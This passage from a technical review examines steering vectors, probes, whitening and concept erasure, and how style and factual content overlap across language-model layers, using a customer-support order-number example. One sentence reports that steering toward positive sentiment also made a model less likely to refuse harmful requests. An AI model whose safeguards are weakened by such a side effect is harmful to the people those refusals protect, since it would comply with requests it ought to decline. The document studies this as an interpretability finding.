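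*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* also examined how many pairs are needed for a stable vector, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. For most sets, the vector from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from all 500. Because the 150 pairs were among the 500, noise alone would give a cosine of about √(150/500), or 0.55, far below 0.95. The two texts in each pair differed by a single answer token. Whole messages in two styles differ in many more ways, so 150 pairs is better treated as a minimum.

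### Scale and whitening

Activations usually get longer with depth, because each layer adds to the residual stream. If they are three times as long at layer 20 as at layer 10, the raw distance between formal and informal texts can triple without any improvement in separability. AUC, d′, the signal-to-noise ratio and cosines can be compared across layers, unlike raw distances, because they don't change when every activation at a layer is multiplied by the same factor.

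Scale can also vary between axes within a layer. Suppose 25 formal and 25 informal texts differ by 4 on average along a style axis, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Another axis, perhaps for message length, has a standard deviation of 10 and no true difference between the groups. With so few texts, the group means will typically differ by about 2.8 along the length axis by chance. A nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns each text to the group with the closer mean, would get only about 61% of new texts right if the scatter is normally distributed, because variation in length dominates the distances. Dividing each axis by its overall standard deviation, 10 for length and about 2.2 for style, raises this to about 97%.

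Whitening rescales the activations and removes the correlations between dimensions, so that all directions have equal variance. In the raw activations of Wang and colleagues' emotion study, one or two large directions dominated every emotion's mean, and nearest-centroid accuracy was 0.24–0.40, compared with 0.20 for guessing. After whitening, accuracy exceeded 0.90. Someone who looked only at raw distances would have concluded that the model hardly represented emotion.

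Whitening can also make arbitrary groups of texts look separable. When there are fewer texts than dimensions, full whitening puts all the training texts at equal distances from one another. Each text is then closest to its own group's mean, because that mean includes it, so accuracy on the training texts is 100% for any labels. With 125 texts and 3,584 dimensions, a fair test requires texts that weren't used to compute the whitening or the means. Wang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation for their probes, training on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest.

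Whitening changes how well one can read style, but it doesn't by itself provide a better steering vector. Converting the difference of means from the whitened space back to the original space returns v.

### Separable but entangled

Each of these measures describes only one property, so none shows how style and facts relate. For example, four messages might say, in informal or formal language, that an order arrives on Friday or Monday. At some layer, switching to formal language might add (5, 0) to the activation, and switching from Friday to Monday might add (3, 4).

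| Message | Activation (x, y) | Style probe, x − 0.75y | Day probe, y | Position along day direction, 0.6x + 0.8y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal, Friday | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Formal, Friday | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Informal, Monday | (3, 4) | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Formal, Monday | (8, 4) | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The style probe and the day probe both classify perfectly, with thresholds of 2.5 and 2. But the unit style direction is (1, 0) and the unit day direction is (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine between them is 0.6. Adding 5 units along the style direction therefore also moves an activation 5 × 0.6 = 3 units along the day direction, toward Monday.

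Whether the model then writes "Monday" depends on how its later layers read the day. If they use y, adding style never changes the answer. They might instead use the position along the day direction with a threshold of 4, which also classifies all four messages correctly. Then 5 units of style leave the informal Friday message at 3, below the threshold, but 7 units move it to 4.2 and change the day. It is therefore worth computing both the cosine between the two difference-of-means vectors and the change that v causes in a fact probe's score. If either is large compared with the distance to the threshold, steering may change the fact. Even if both are small, steering could still change it, because the later layers may read the fact in some third way.

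Noise makes vectors look more independent than they are. If the style and fact vectors each have a cosine of 0.89 with their true directions and their errors are unrelated, a true cosine of 0.6 will appear as about 0.47. A few dominant dimensions can have the opposite effect, giving unrelated vectors a sizeable cosine. One can estimate this background cosine by splitting the same texts at random many times and measuring the cosine between each split's difference of means and the style vector.

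This kind of entanglement affects behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* cites earlier work in which steering toward positive sentiment also made a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. It adds that some concepts, such as sentiment and toxicity, may inherently overlap, because toxic text is usually negative.

### Erasing one property and reading the other

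Another way to test for overlap is to remove style from the activations and check whether a probe can still predict the facts. *LEACE* (2023) introduced a widely used removal method, which edits the activations so that no dimension covaries with the style label. With two styles, this means that both groups have the same mean activation. A linear probe trained on the edited activations then predicts style no better than a constant guess. LEACE uses the edit that achieves this with the smallest change to the activations.

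In the four-message example, LEACE moves the two Friday messages to their midpoint, (2.5, 0), and the two Monday messages to theirs, (5.5, 4). This erases style but leaves the day perfectly readable. Yet adding 7 units of style at the same layer could turn Friday into Monday, so passing the erasure test is weak evidence that steering is safe. With two styles, LEACE removes only one direction out of thousands, and facts can easily survive in the others. If fact accuracy falls on a crossed corpus, that is much better evidence that style and facts overlap.

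Real documents behave somewhat like the example. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) used LEACE to erase language from the embeddings (vectors representing whole documents) of Swiss court case summaries. This made it easier to find the summary of the same case in another language in every comparison except one, where retrieval was already perfect. Someone with a crossed corpus can run the same test on style by erasing it at a layer and checking whether each formal message's nearest neighbour is its own informal version. The paper also points out that an eraser may remove wanted information that the evaluation doesn't cover, so a good result for delivery days is little evidence about order numbers.

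A fall in fact accuracy after erasing style needs to be compared with the fall after erasing something irrelevant. This comparison matters most for INLP, an older method that repeatedly trains a classifier and deletes the direction it used. *LEACE* reports that INLP often has to delete several dozen dimensions, and deleting that many could damage facts even if the dimensions had nothing to do with style. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) included a suitable control when it applied LEACE to BERT, an older text encoder. Erasing sentiment shrank the distances between minimally different texts by 2.6% at layer 3 and 7.2% at layer 9, while random erasures of matched size changed them by less than 1%. The effects were confined to the intended concept in 8 of 11 checks.

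*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes SPLINCE as an erasure method that has the same condition as LEACE but also preserves the covariance between the activations and a second label. This is useful for editing a model but not for measuring overlap, because the method is designed to keep the facts readable.

Linear erasure can also leave a property in nonlinear form. If formal texts are split evenly between −3 and +3 on some axis and informal texts lie at 0, the means are equal and a linear probe fails, but squaring the values separates the groups. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), a nonlinear probe can readily recover an attribute after linear erasure. The model's later layers are also nonlinear, so they might use style information that a linear probe can no longer find.

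To get a layer profile, one should erase and probe at the same layer, starting each time from the unedited model. Erasing at several layers together is a different experiment, because each edit changes the activations of all later layers. *LEACE* accounts for this by fitting its edits in order from the first layer to the last.

*Amnesic Probing* (2020) erases a property from a model's representations, runs the rest of the model and measures how the predictions change. Like the earlier probing studies, it found that models don't always use the information a probe can detect. For the parcel messages, this would mean erasing style at one layer and checking whether the model still reproduces 48213.

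### Different vectors, same behaviour

*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* argues that even if adding a vector v makes the text more formal, it doesn't follow that v is the model's formality direction.

Adding a small steering vector αv to the activations changes the output scores by approximately αJv. J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each output score changes per unit change in each activation. If a vector u satisfies Ju = 0, then J(v + u) = Jv, so v and v + u have the same approximate effect. For example, suppose adding (x, y) changes the formality score by x + 2y. Then (4, 2), (0, 4) and (8, 0) all raise the score by 8, even though (0, 4) and (8, 0) are perpendicular.

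The mathematics holds, but J depends on the prompt. For two vectors to be equivalent in general, their difference must have no effect on the output for any prompt, and the argument doesn't establish how many such differences exist in a real model. The paper estimates the inactive space by counting the directions in which activations vary noticeably over 200 prompts, and finds 59 such directions out of 4,096 at the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But 200 prompts can't reveal more than 199 directions of variation, and a direction in which activations rarely vary may still affect the output when someone adds a vector along it.

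The experiments on behaviour are less convincing than the theory. They compared outputs from adding v alone with outputs from adding v plus a random vector perpendicular to it. For formality, classifier scores differed by an average of 0.06 standard deviations in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, below the usual cutoff of 0.2 for a small effect. But these random vectors had length 1, which may be tiny next to v. Adding perpendicular vectors as long as v changed the next-token scores considerably. In the formality test, the change was 54% as large as the effect of v itself in Llama and 94% in Qwen.

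The paper emphasises that these changes were smaller than those from replacing v with a random vector of the same length, but much of that difference is due to geometry. Replacing a vector with a perpendicular one of equal length moves the activation √2 times as far as adding the perpendicular one does, so geometry alone would make the ratio of the smaller changes to the larger ones about 0.71. The ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen and between 0.47 and 0.68 in Llama, so v had more effect than a random direction in Llama.

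Another comparison used two methods to extract sentiment vectors in Llama. The vectors had a cosine of −0.54, yet the resulting sentiment scores differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. The paper counts this as equivalence, but it could also mean that neither vector changed sentiment much.

Vectors with equal effects on style can have different effects on content, which matters when the facts must be preserved. Suppose adding (x, y) also changes the model's preference for the correct order number by −y. Of the three vectors that raise formality by 8, (0, 4) lowers that preference by 4, (4, 2) lowers it by 2, and (8, 0) leaves it unchanged. A formality classifier would score all three the same, so only a test of the order number would show the difference.

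## Where styles become distinguishable

In some published layer profiles, styles become distinguishable in the first few layers, and in others past the middle. Much of this difference comes from the choice of measure and of styles. In one of the earliest studies, styles could be distinguished well at nearly every layer.

### Sentiment, emotion and Shakespeare in Alpaca-7B

Konen and colleagues used three English datasets. The largest has 542,000 restaurant reviews from Yelp, labelled positive or negative. They also took 5,000 comments from GoEmotions, a collection of 58,000 Reddit comments, choosing ones that clearly express sadness, joy, fear, anger, surprise or disgust. The third dataset pairs 18,395 Shakespearean sentences with modern translations. Only this last one resembles a crossed design, because positive and negative reviews usually describe different meals, and people rarely write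 an angry comment and a joyful one about the same event.

On 10,000 Yelp sentences, the AUC for sentiment was at least 0.97 from layer 3 onward and almost perfect at layers 18 to 20. The highest AUC for Shakespearean versus modern English was 0.96. For the six emotions, the AUC was about 0.91 at layers 18 to 20, the only layers reported for that dataset. Konen and colleagues concluded that these layers were candidates for effective steering and added their vectors only there.

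The sentiment profile is too flat to support that choice. They count 33 layers in the model, so about 30 of them scored between 0.97 and 1. They could have justified steering at layers 10 to 12 or 25 to 27 with nearly the same AUCs.

AUC also compresses differences near its ceiling. If the probe's scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.97 corresponds to a d′ of 2.7 and an AUC of 0.99 to a d′ of 3.3, so d′ rises by almost a quarter while AUC rises by 0.02. Plotting d′ would make the layers easier to rank, though it wouldn't show that the top-ranked layer steers best.

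Before probing, Konen and colleagues had found in a pre-study on a smaller part of the data that steering worked best at layers 18 to 20. The pre-study used trained vectors, each optimised until adding it made the model produce one particular sentence from an empty prompt. The pre-study is better evidence than the probes because it involved steering, but the paper gives no scores for it.

Sentiment is probably readable so early because individual words express it. Konen and colleagues scored the steered outputs with VADER, a tool that relies largely on a list of positive and negative words. A probe on restaurant reviews needs little more than such a list, and the embedding distinguishes "delicious" from "disgusting" before any layer has run. Konen and colleagues also trained probes on three consecutive layers and on all layers together. These did only slightly better than single-layer probes,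 which suggests that the layers carry much the same information about sentiment.

### What steering at those layers did

On the 49 subjective prompts, the vectors moved VADER's scores in the intended direction. Difference-of-means vectors had a stronger effect than trained ones, and steering toward positive worked better than toward negative. Emotion vectors built from all 5,000 comments also raised a classifier's score for the target emotion. For comparison, Konen and colleagues asked the unsteered model to answer "in a positive manner" or "in an angry manner". This barely changed sentiment but had a much larger effect on emotion.

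On the 50 factual prompts, emotion changed as little as sentiment did. Questions such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?" have one-line answers, which leave little room for tone. The subjective prompts would have been a better test for factual side effects. One of them, "How do caterpillars turn into butterflies?", calls for several sentences of biology, but the classifiers scored only the feeling in the answers.

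The published examples show how much content a sentiment vector can change. When asked for an anecdote about a vacation, the model described a relaxing family trip to the beach when steered toward positive sentiment, and racist abuse and a physical attack when steered toward negative. The change isn't an error in an invented anecdote, but the same vector might cause a customer-service assistant to make up a complaint.

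Another prompt was about a typical family's day in 1980. With the positive vector, the answer was mostly about breakfast, lunch and dinner. Konen and colleagues attribute this to the restaurant reviews. Both groups of reviews are about restaurants, so subtracting their means should cancel out food in general. But perhaps satisfied customers write more about the food and dissatisfied ones more about the service.

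The emotion data also include a case where better probe scores did not come with better steering. Only 89 comments yielded usable trained vectors. At layer 19, probes distinguished the emotions better using these vectors (AUC 0.82) than using the activations of the same comments (AUC 0.74). But at higher strengths, the trained vectors made the model repeat a keyword such as "sadly" instead of writing sentences. Difference-of-means vectors from the same comments were more stable, but on subjective prompts they pushed the model toward joy whatever the target emotion. With so few texts, the difference in AUC may be due to chance, as Konen and colleagues acknowledge.

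### Why other studies find different layers

Zhang and colleagues used probes to distinguish users' texts from GPT-3.5's. The AUC started above 0.85 and increased with depth. When they steered at different layers, they got the best results from about layer 15 upward. The two results agree only loosely, since the AUC was highest at the top of the model, while steering worked best across most of its upper half.

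One of their examples helps explain why even the lowest layers do well. For a user who writes parenting headlines, the tokens from past headlines that best matched the style vector were a colon, "ips" (from "tips"), "for", "What" and "Need". A probe can pick up such habits from the tokens themselves. More abstract aspects of style, such as irony, depend on how words combine and may become readable only in later layers.

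Simple stylistic features can also be readable throughout a model even when the model doesn't use them well. In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) studied versions of ModernBERT, which encodes text rather than generating it. They had fine-tuned these versions to recognise whether the same team of researchers wrote two passages. One version averages each passage's token vectors before comparing passages. Another, called late interaction, matches each token with the most similar token in the other passage.

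Probes for word length, punctuation and function words gave nearly the same results at every layer in the late-interaction version, the averaging version and an off-the-shelf model with no authorship training. Yet late interaction found 48.5% of the matching passages in its top 20 results, while averaging found only 12.1%. The probes didn't measure what made late interaction better. A ceiling effect can't explain their similar results, because even word length, the most readable feature, had an R² of only 0.58.

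Kulumba and colleagues also tried to locate the layer where each version uses authorship information. They ran a passage by the wrong authors through the model, replaced its activations at one layer with those from a passage by the right authors, and checked whether the model now ranked it correctly. By this test, averaging consolidates the information at layer 10 and late interaction at layer 16. These numbers are hard to interpret. Later layers compute only from the activations they receive, so replacing all the activations at any one layer, as the paper describes, should restore late interaction's score almost completely. But the reported recovery is at or below chance in much of the lower half of the model.

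Alshomary, Varimalla and colleagues (2025) found in *Layered Insights* that combining several layers made authorship attribution more robust on texts from new domains, and that different layers specialised in different stylistic features. If so, "the style layer" is a poor target even for detection, unless one first specifies which stylistic feature to detect.

Several recent studies look at personality and persona, which overlap with style because a character affects how a model writes. *DPN-LE* (2026) recorded activations inside the feed-forward blocks for high and low levels of five personality traits, then plotted them using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation. *Steering at the Source* (2026) computed persona vectors at each layer and looked for the point where their direction changes sharply. The table compares the layers from these studies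 with the earlier sentiment result.

| Study | Model | Sign of style or persona | Layer | Normalised depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Konen and colleagues | Alpaca-7B | probe AUC reaches 0.97 | 3 | 0.09 |
| *DPN-LE* | LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | separate clusters in a PCA plot | 12 | 0.39 |
| *DPN-LE* | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | separate clusters in a PCA plot | 14 | 0.52 |
| *Steering at the Source* | Llama-3.1-8B | persona vector changes direction | 14 | 0.45 |
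| *Steering at the Source* | Qwen2.5-7B | persona vector changes direction | 20 | 0.74 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, one method gives layer 14 and the other gives layer 20. These results are compatible because high-trait and low-trait texts can form separate clusters at layer 14 while the direction between the clusters keeps changing until layer 20.

The clusters in *DPN-LE* are also consistent with the early sentiment result. A PCA plot shows only the few directions along which activations vary most, and at layer 5 those may reflect topic or length. A probe could find a smaller difference between high and low traits in another direction. The layer where clusters appear is therefore better read as the one where the trait becomes a large part of the variation.

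*Beyond Static Personas* (2026) counted the neurons in each layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B whose activity differs between contrasting personality prompts. The middle layers had the most of these neurons on every topic. But which neurons were active varied considerably with the topic, so a persona vector built from texts about one situation may not work as well in another.

The best layer for telling styles apart can depend on which styles one compares, even with one measure and one model. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) probed emotions in a speech model with 32 layers. Accuracy for angry versus happy rose from 0.567 at layer 0 to 0.692 at layer 8 and peaked at 0.767 at layer 27, near the top of the model. For angry versus surprised, accuracy was already 0.908 at layer 8 and peaked at 0.925 at layer 11, about a third of the way up.

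The same paper reports that the steering vectors for angry, happy and surprised point in very similar directions. Yet a probe can tell the three apart at layer 24 with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The paper concludes that the activations contain the distinction but the steering vectors do not capture it. If so, moving to a layer with higher probe accuracy may not help, but a better way of computing the vector might.

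*A Universal Vibe?* (2026) studied formality using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It found ten features for informal language shared across languages at layer 20, the layer used in its main experiment, and nine at layer 9. Steering with the layer-20 features changed the formality of the output, even in six languages that were not used to find them. The shared features at layer 9 suggest that the model represents formality over a wide range of depths.

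Some researchers take the layer range from earlier work. *PersonaManifold* (2026), for example, selects one layer per model from layers 12 to 20, citing previous findings that persona information concentrates there. This is reasonable for narrowing a search, but the same layer number falls at different relative depths in models of different sizes. Layer 20 is at a normalised depth of 0.65 in a 32-layer model and 0.74 in a 28-layer one.

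### Empathetic and formal replies in LLaMA-3.2-3B

*Knowledge-Graph-Gated Defactualization for Style-Controllable and Fact-Preserving Generation in Agentic Conversational AI* (Shrivastava, Nandu and Mundotiya, 2026) compares two style directions. Its application is customer support, where a reply should sound empathetic or formal and still contain the right order number. The method protects the facts by withholding them from the model while it generates the reply.

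Suppose a customer writes, "Alex here, order 48213 is late." The method has three main steps:

1. Mask: a program finds the details and replaces them with placeholders, giving "CUSTOMER_NAME here, order ORDER_ID is late." It finds order numbers and products by pattern matching, names with a language-processing tool, and urgency and sentiment with word lists. It stores the values in a small knowledge graph, a network of linked facts, with a confidence score for each.
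2. Steer: the language model writes a reply to the masked message while the style vector is added at one layer. The reply might be, "We are sorry, CUSTOMER_NAME. We are looking into order ORDER_ID."
3. Restore: the program replaces each placeholder with the stored value that has the highest confidence. It deletes any placeholder it can't fill.

The model can't change 48213 to 48231 because its input contains the placeholder ORDER_ID instead of the number. If the model leaves out ORDER_ID, however, the program can't restore the number. The texts used to compute the style vectors also have placeholders in place of names and order numbers, so no real ones can become part of a vector.

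For each style, Shrivastava and colleagues collected pairs of in-style and out-of-style texts and took the difference δ between the two activations in each pair. They computed a direction for the style in three ways: averaging the differences, training a logistic-regression probe on the activations, and using PCA. For PCA, they pooled every δ with its reverse, −δ, and found the line along which these vectors spread most. They scaled each direction to length 1.

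They then measured the cosine between the empathetic and the formal direction at each of the model's 28 layers. The average over layers was 0.41 with PCA, 0.49 with the probe and 0.53 with the difference of means. They chose PCA because it gave the most distinct directions.

A low cosine between two style directions doesn't mean that a method has captured either style well, because two random directions in a space this large would also have a cosine near zero. PCA can also pick a direction that has nothing to do with style. For example, if two pairs have differences of (2, 5) and (2, −5), the difference of means points along the first axis, where both pairs change by 2. PCA picks the second axis because the differences spread most along it, even though they average to zero there.

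The expected cosine also depends on the out-of-style texts, which the paper doesn't describe in detail. If both styles were contrasted with the same neutral texts, and the empathetic, formal and neutral means were all equally far apart, the two directions would be sides of an equilateral triangle, with a 60° angle between them and a cosine of 0.5. Values from 0.41 to 0.53 may therefore be due almost entirely to a shared baseline.

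### Layers 6–10, and steering at layer 16

In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the empathetic and formal directions differed most around layers 6 to 10 (normalised depth 0.22 to 0.37). Shrivastava and colleagues steered at layer 16 (depth 0.59). They note that their procedure for choosing the layer and strength does not necessarily find the layer where the styles are most separable.

The paper does not report a comparison between steering at layers 6 to 10 and steering at layer 16, so the earlier layers could work better, worse or equally well.

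The profile also doesn't measure how separable the two groups of texts are, because cosine ignores how far each mean lies from neutral. Suppose that at one layer the empathetic and formal means each lie 0.1 from the neutral mean, in perpendicular directions, and that texts scatter around their means with a standard deviation of 1. The cosine is 0, but the two means are only 0.14 apart and the groups overlap almost completely. At another layer with the same scatter, the means might each lie 5 from neutral, with a cosine of 0.5 between the directions. The two means are then 5 apart and the groups hardly overlap, even though the cosine is higher.

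Shrivastava and colleagues also plot the distance between the two directions. For vectors of length 1, the cosine already determines it:

distance = √(2 − 2 cos)

The cosine determines the distance, so a cosine of 0.41 always gives a distance of 1.09, and 0.53 always gives 0.97. The distance curve's agreement with the cosine curve therefore isn't independent evidence for layers 6 to 10.

The sign of the PCA directions could be a more serious problem. PCA finds a line, which v and −v describe equally well. Zhang and colleagues, who tried the same calculation for user styles, point out that including the reversed differences makes the result independent of which text in a pair counts as positive. The result therefore can't show which end of the line is formal. If the software returns one of the two directions reversed at some layer, a cosine of 0.5 becomes −0.5 and the distance rises from 1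 to 1.73, so the layer would seem to separate the styles unusually well.

A few such reversals could explain PCA's apparent advantage. If the true cosine were 0.53 at all 28 layers, reversing one direction at three of them would lower the average to 0.42. The usual remedy is to reverse v whenever v · mean(δ) is negative, meaning that v points away from the average difference. The paper does not state this rule, though the released code may apply it.

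The steered replies give some reason to check the signs. On a word-list measure of empathy, LLaMA-3.2-3B's formal replies scored 0.0345 and its empathetic replies only 0.0090. The formal replies also scored higher in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and LLaMA-3.1-8B. But the empathetic replies were easier to read in all three models, as one would expect, so the word list may be a poor measure. The prompt also depends on the requested style, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference comes from steering.

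Even with the right signs, the profile only compares one style with another, so it doesn't show whether either style direction overlaps with the directions for an order number or a delivery day. At layers 6 to 10, the empathetic and formal directions could be far apart while both overlap with the order number's direction.

### How many details came back

To test whether masking preserves facts, Shrivastava and colleagues ran 100 support cases through LLaMA-2-7B-chat twice, once with masking and restoring and once with steering alone. Both runs used the same vector, layer and strength. They measured entity coverage, the share of the values in a message's knowledge graph that appear word for word in the reply. For empathetic replies, coverage was 0.0056 with masking and restoring and 0.0000 with steering alone.

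In the main study, this model's messages had about 7.5 values each, so 100 messages contain roughly 750 values. A coverage of 0.0056 means that about four of those values reached the customer. Shrivastava and colleagues call the gain modest but statistically significant, with an effect size of 0.225 standard deviations and a corrected p-value of 0.0001. These two figures are hard to reconcile, because with 100 replies per condition, an effect of that size gives a p-value of about 0.11 on the Welch t-test they used, or 0.03 on a paired test, before correction for multiple comparisons.

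Coverage was also low, from 0.012 to 0.037, in the main study, which had 600 cases and six LLaMA models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. Shrivastava and colleagues attribute this to the steered models leaving placeholders out of their replies. No unfilled placeholder reached the customer, but because the program deletes them, this is little evidence that the facts survived.

Coverage also measures more than facts, because the knowledge graph includes labels for urgency and sentiment. A good reply doesn't need to repeat that the customer is angry. Replies repeated urgency values more often than any other type, so a reply containing the word "urgent" can score as well as one containing the order number.

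The comparison has no unsteered run, so the zero for steering alone doesn't establish that the vector destroys details from the prompt. With this prompt and a limit of 120 tokens, the model might seldom repeat an order number even without steering. Running the same 100 messages without a vector would show which explanation is right.

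## Where factual content appears, and whether it overlaps with style

The layers where factual content appears depend on whether the model is recalling a fact, copying it from the prompt, or judging a statement as true or false. A layer profile for style gives no information about where those layers are.

### Recalling a fact

Suppose the prompt is "Rotterdam is in the country of", and the model's tokenizer splits the name into "Rotter" and "dam". Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied prompts like this in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. They describe recall in three steps:

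1. At "dam", the last token of the subject, the early feed-forward blocks add many attributes of Rotterdam to the residual stream, perhaps "Dutch", "port" and "Netherlands".
2. Attention brings information about the relation, "in the country of", to the final position, where the model will predict the answer.
3. In later layers, attention heads at the final position use the relation to pick out the matching attribute at "dam" and bring it over.

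To find out which layers move information to the final position, Geva and colleagues blocked that position's attention to the subject in a few adjacent layers at a time. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens cut the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers.

They also applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For "Iron Man", these included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "armor". The share of the top 50 tokens that also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The share was 4.1% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J for the average of the subject's embeddings, before any layer had run.

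An earlier method, causal tracing, had pointed to the middle layers instead. In causal tracing, researchers corrupt the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the right answer, then restore activations saved from a normal run to see which ones recover it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) used this method to argue that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers store facts, and found that edits to facts also worked best there. The two results may be compatible, because restoring the residual stream at a middle layer also restores everything that earlier layers wrote at that position. Tracing can therefore show where the information is available without showing which layer supplied it.

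### Many layers for one fact

Later work has kept the broad outline but no longer assigns each fact to a single layer. In every language model it tested, *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found recall both in early layers at the subject's tokens and in middle-to-late layers at the last token. The type of block involved varies more across models. According to *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), recall depends mostly on early feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but on early attention blocks in models based on Qwen.

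Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers must process the subject of a prompt. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they took the activations at her name after a given layer and copied them into every later layer at the same position. The earliest layer from which the copied activations still led the model to answer "German" marks the point after which the name needs no more processing.

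They then looked for layers that the model could skip before that point. For example, they might feed Merkel's embedding straight into layer 4 and the result straight into layer 8, while the skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates. If the answer was still "German" and not "English", the model didn't need the skipped layers. They called the remaining layers a path and repeated the search for 2,000 facts per model.

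| Average over facts | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer where the main path ends | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Normalised depth of that layer | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Length of the main path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Share of facts with a different backup path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the backup path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |
| Normalised depth of that layer | 0.45 | 0.52 |

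Hochman and colleagues conclude that several layers contribute to each fact and that most facts have more than one route. They acknowledge that the model may not use the backup routes when nobody intervenes.

They also describe the attribute as fully available at the end of the main path, which goes further than the test supports. Copying activations forward stops further processing at the name's position, but the final position still runs through every layer. The name's activation at layer 5 might therefore only identify Merkel clearly enough for the model to retrieve her language at the final position. A probe for "German" could fail at that layer even though the model passes the test.

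*Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that testing one layer at a time can be misleading. Restoring any single feed-forward block had an effect of about 0.03 or less, where a larger number means more of the correct prediction was recovered. Restoring blocks 1 to 8 together had an effect of 0.781, although their individual effects add up to at most about 0.24. Adding the attention block of layer 0 raised the effect to 0.943. Diffusion language models fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right, so these layer numbers may not apply to left-to-right models.

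### Steering after the facts have arrived

One possible rule based on these results is to add the style vector after recall has finished. In LLaMA 3.1 8B, the average main path ends before layer 5, so a vector added at layer 16 would come too late to disturb most lookups at the subject.

But the answer still has to reach the final position, and Geva and colleagues found that this happens mostly in the middle and upper layers, so a vector at layer 16 could interfere with it. The subject's information also doesn't all leave at one point. When Hochman and colleagues kept only the final activation of the main path and replaced everything before it with activations for another subject, LLaMA lost the answer for 44.5% of facts and Qwen for 56.1%. For those facts, information about the subject presumably also reaches later tokens at earlier layers.

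The positions that receive the vector matter as much as the layer. If steering starts with the first new token, as in StyleVector, the activations at "Rotterdam" in the customer's message don't change. But the query from the final position does, and if the reply mentions Rotterdam again, the vector affects that mention too. Factual prompts with single-word answers can't show the effect on repeated mentions, because the answer ends before the model names the subject again.

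### Copying an order number

The layer at which a detail from the prompt becomes readable depends on the token position. The number 48213 is readable at its own position before the first layer, because the embedding identifies the token. In the reply, the position just before the number may not contain it until an attention head copies it from the prompt.

Averaging activations over a whole message is the safer default for measuring style, but for a fact probe, that average includes the tokens that state the fact. A probe for Friday versus Monday could then score 100% at every layer just by detecting the word. To measure at which layer the model retrieves the day, the probe has to use activations from the position just before the reply states it.

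Attention also allows a factual side effect that a comparison of style and fact directions at one layer can miss. Each head gives every earlier token a score s and turns the scores into weights:

weight(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

Suppose a message mentions orders 48213 and 70956, and an attention head gives them scores of 4 and 2. Ignoring the other tokens, the attention weights are 0.88 and 0.12. If a style vector changes the query so that the scores become 3.2 and 2.8, the weights become 0.60 and 0.40. The reply might then contain the wrong number, even though the style vector has no component along either number's direction, because the vector changed only how much the head attends to each order.

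The model can also retrieve a detail by more than one route. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied prompts in which a date determines the answer, such as "In 2010, the president of France was". In four models, the date influenced the answer by two routes. In the first, the date changed the representation of the subject, which the final position then read. In the second, the final position read the date directly, and the feed-forward blocks at that position turned it into a preference for the right name. The two contributions added together, and the models used both routes on most prompts. Blocking one route at one layer would therefore understate how much the model relies on the date.

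The same kind of redundancy could exist for an order number, although copying digits is a different task from choosing a president by date. The route a model uses may also depend on wording. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models reading an image sometimes use the image tokens directly and sometimes go through the question tokens, depending on the task and prompt design. A layer located with one support template might therefore not be right for another.

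Geva and colleagues' blocking method would give a more useful profile for order numbers than a probe. If the order number is 48213, one could block attention to it from the position just before the model generates it, a few adjacent layers at a time, and record how far the probability of the correct next token falls. If the tokenizer splits the number into "482" and "13", the model retrieves each piece at a different position, so each needs its own profile.

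### True and false statements

A truth direction is the difference between the mean activations for true statements, such as "Rotterdam is in the Netherlands", and false ones, such as "Rotterdam is in Belgium". True statements also tend to pair words that often occur together, so a probe could score well by detecting familiar pairs rather than truth.

Negated statements help show whether a probe detects truth or only familiar pairs. "Rotterdam is not in Belgium" is true but contains the same unfamiliar pair as the false statement "Rotterdam is in Belgium". On a test set with equal numbers of plain and negated statements, a probe that detects only familiar pairs would classify all the plain ones correctly and all the negated ones incorrectly, for an accuracy of 50%. Testing a probe trained on cities on another topic, such as chemical symbols, checks whether its direction depends on geography.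 Without both tests, a truth probe's accuracy may peak at a layer only because that layer best encodes whether a pair is familiar.

Shen and colleagues found overlap between style and truth in individual attention heads, which are much smaller targets than layers. Two heads in the same layer can differ in how closely style and truth align, and a vector added to the residual stream reaches both heads.

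### Form and content in syllogisms

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion. It is valid if the conclusion follows from the premises, whether or not it is true. This makes it possible to vary the form of an argument separately from the plausibility of its content, just as a crossed set of messages varies style separately from facts:

| | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
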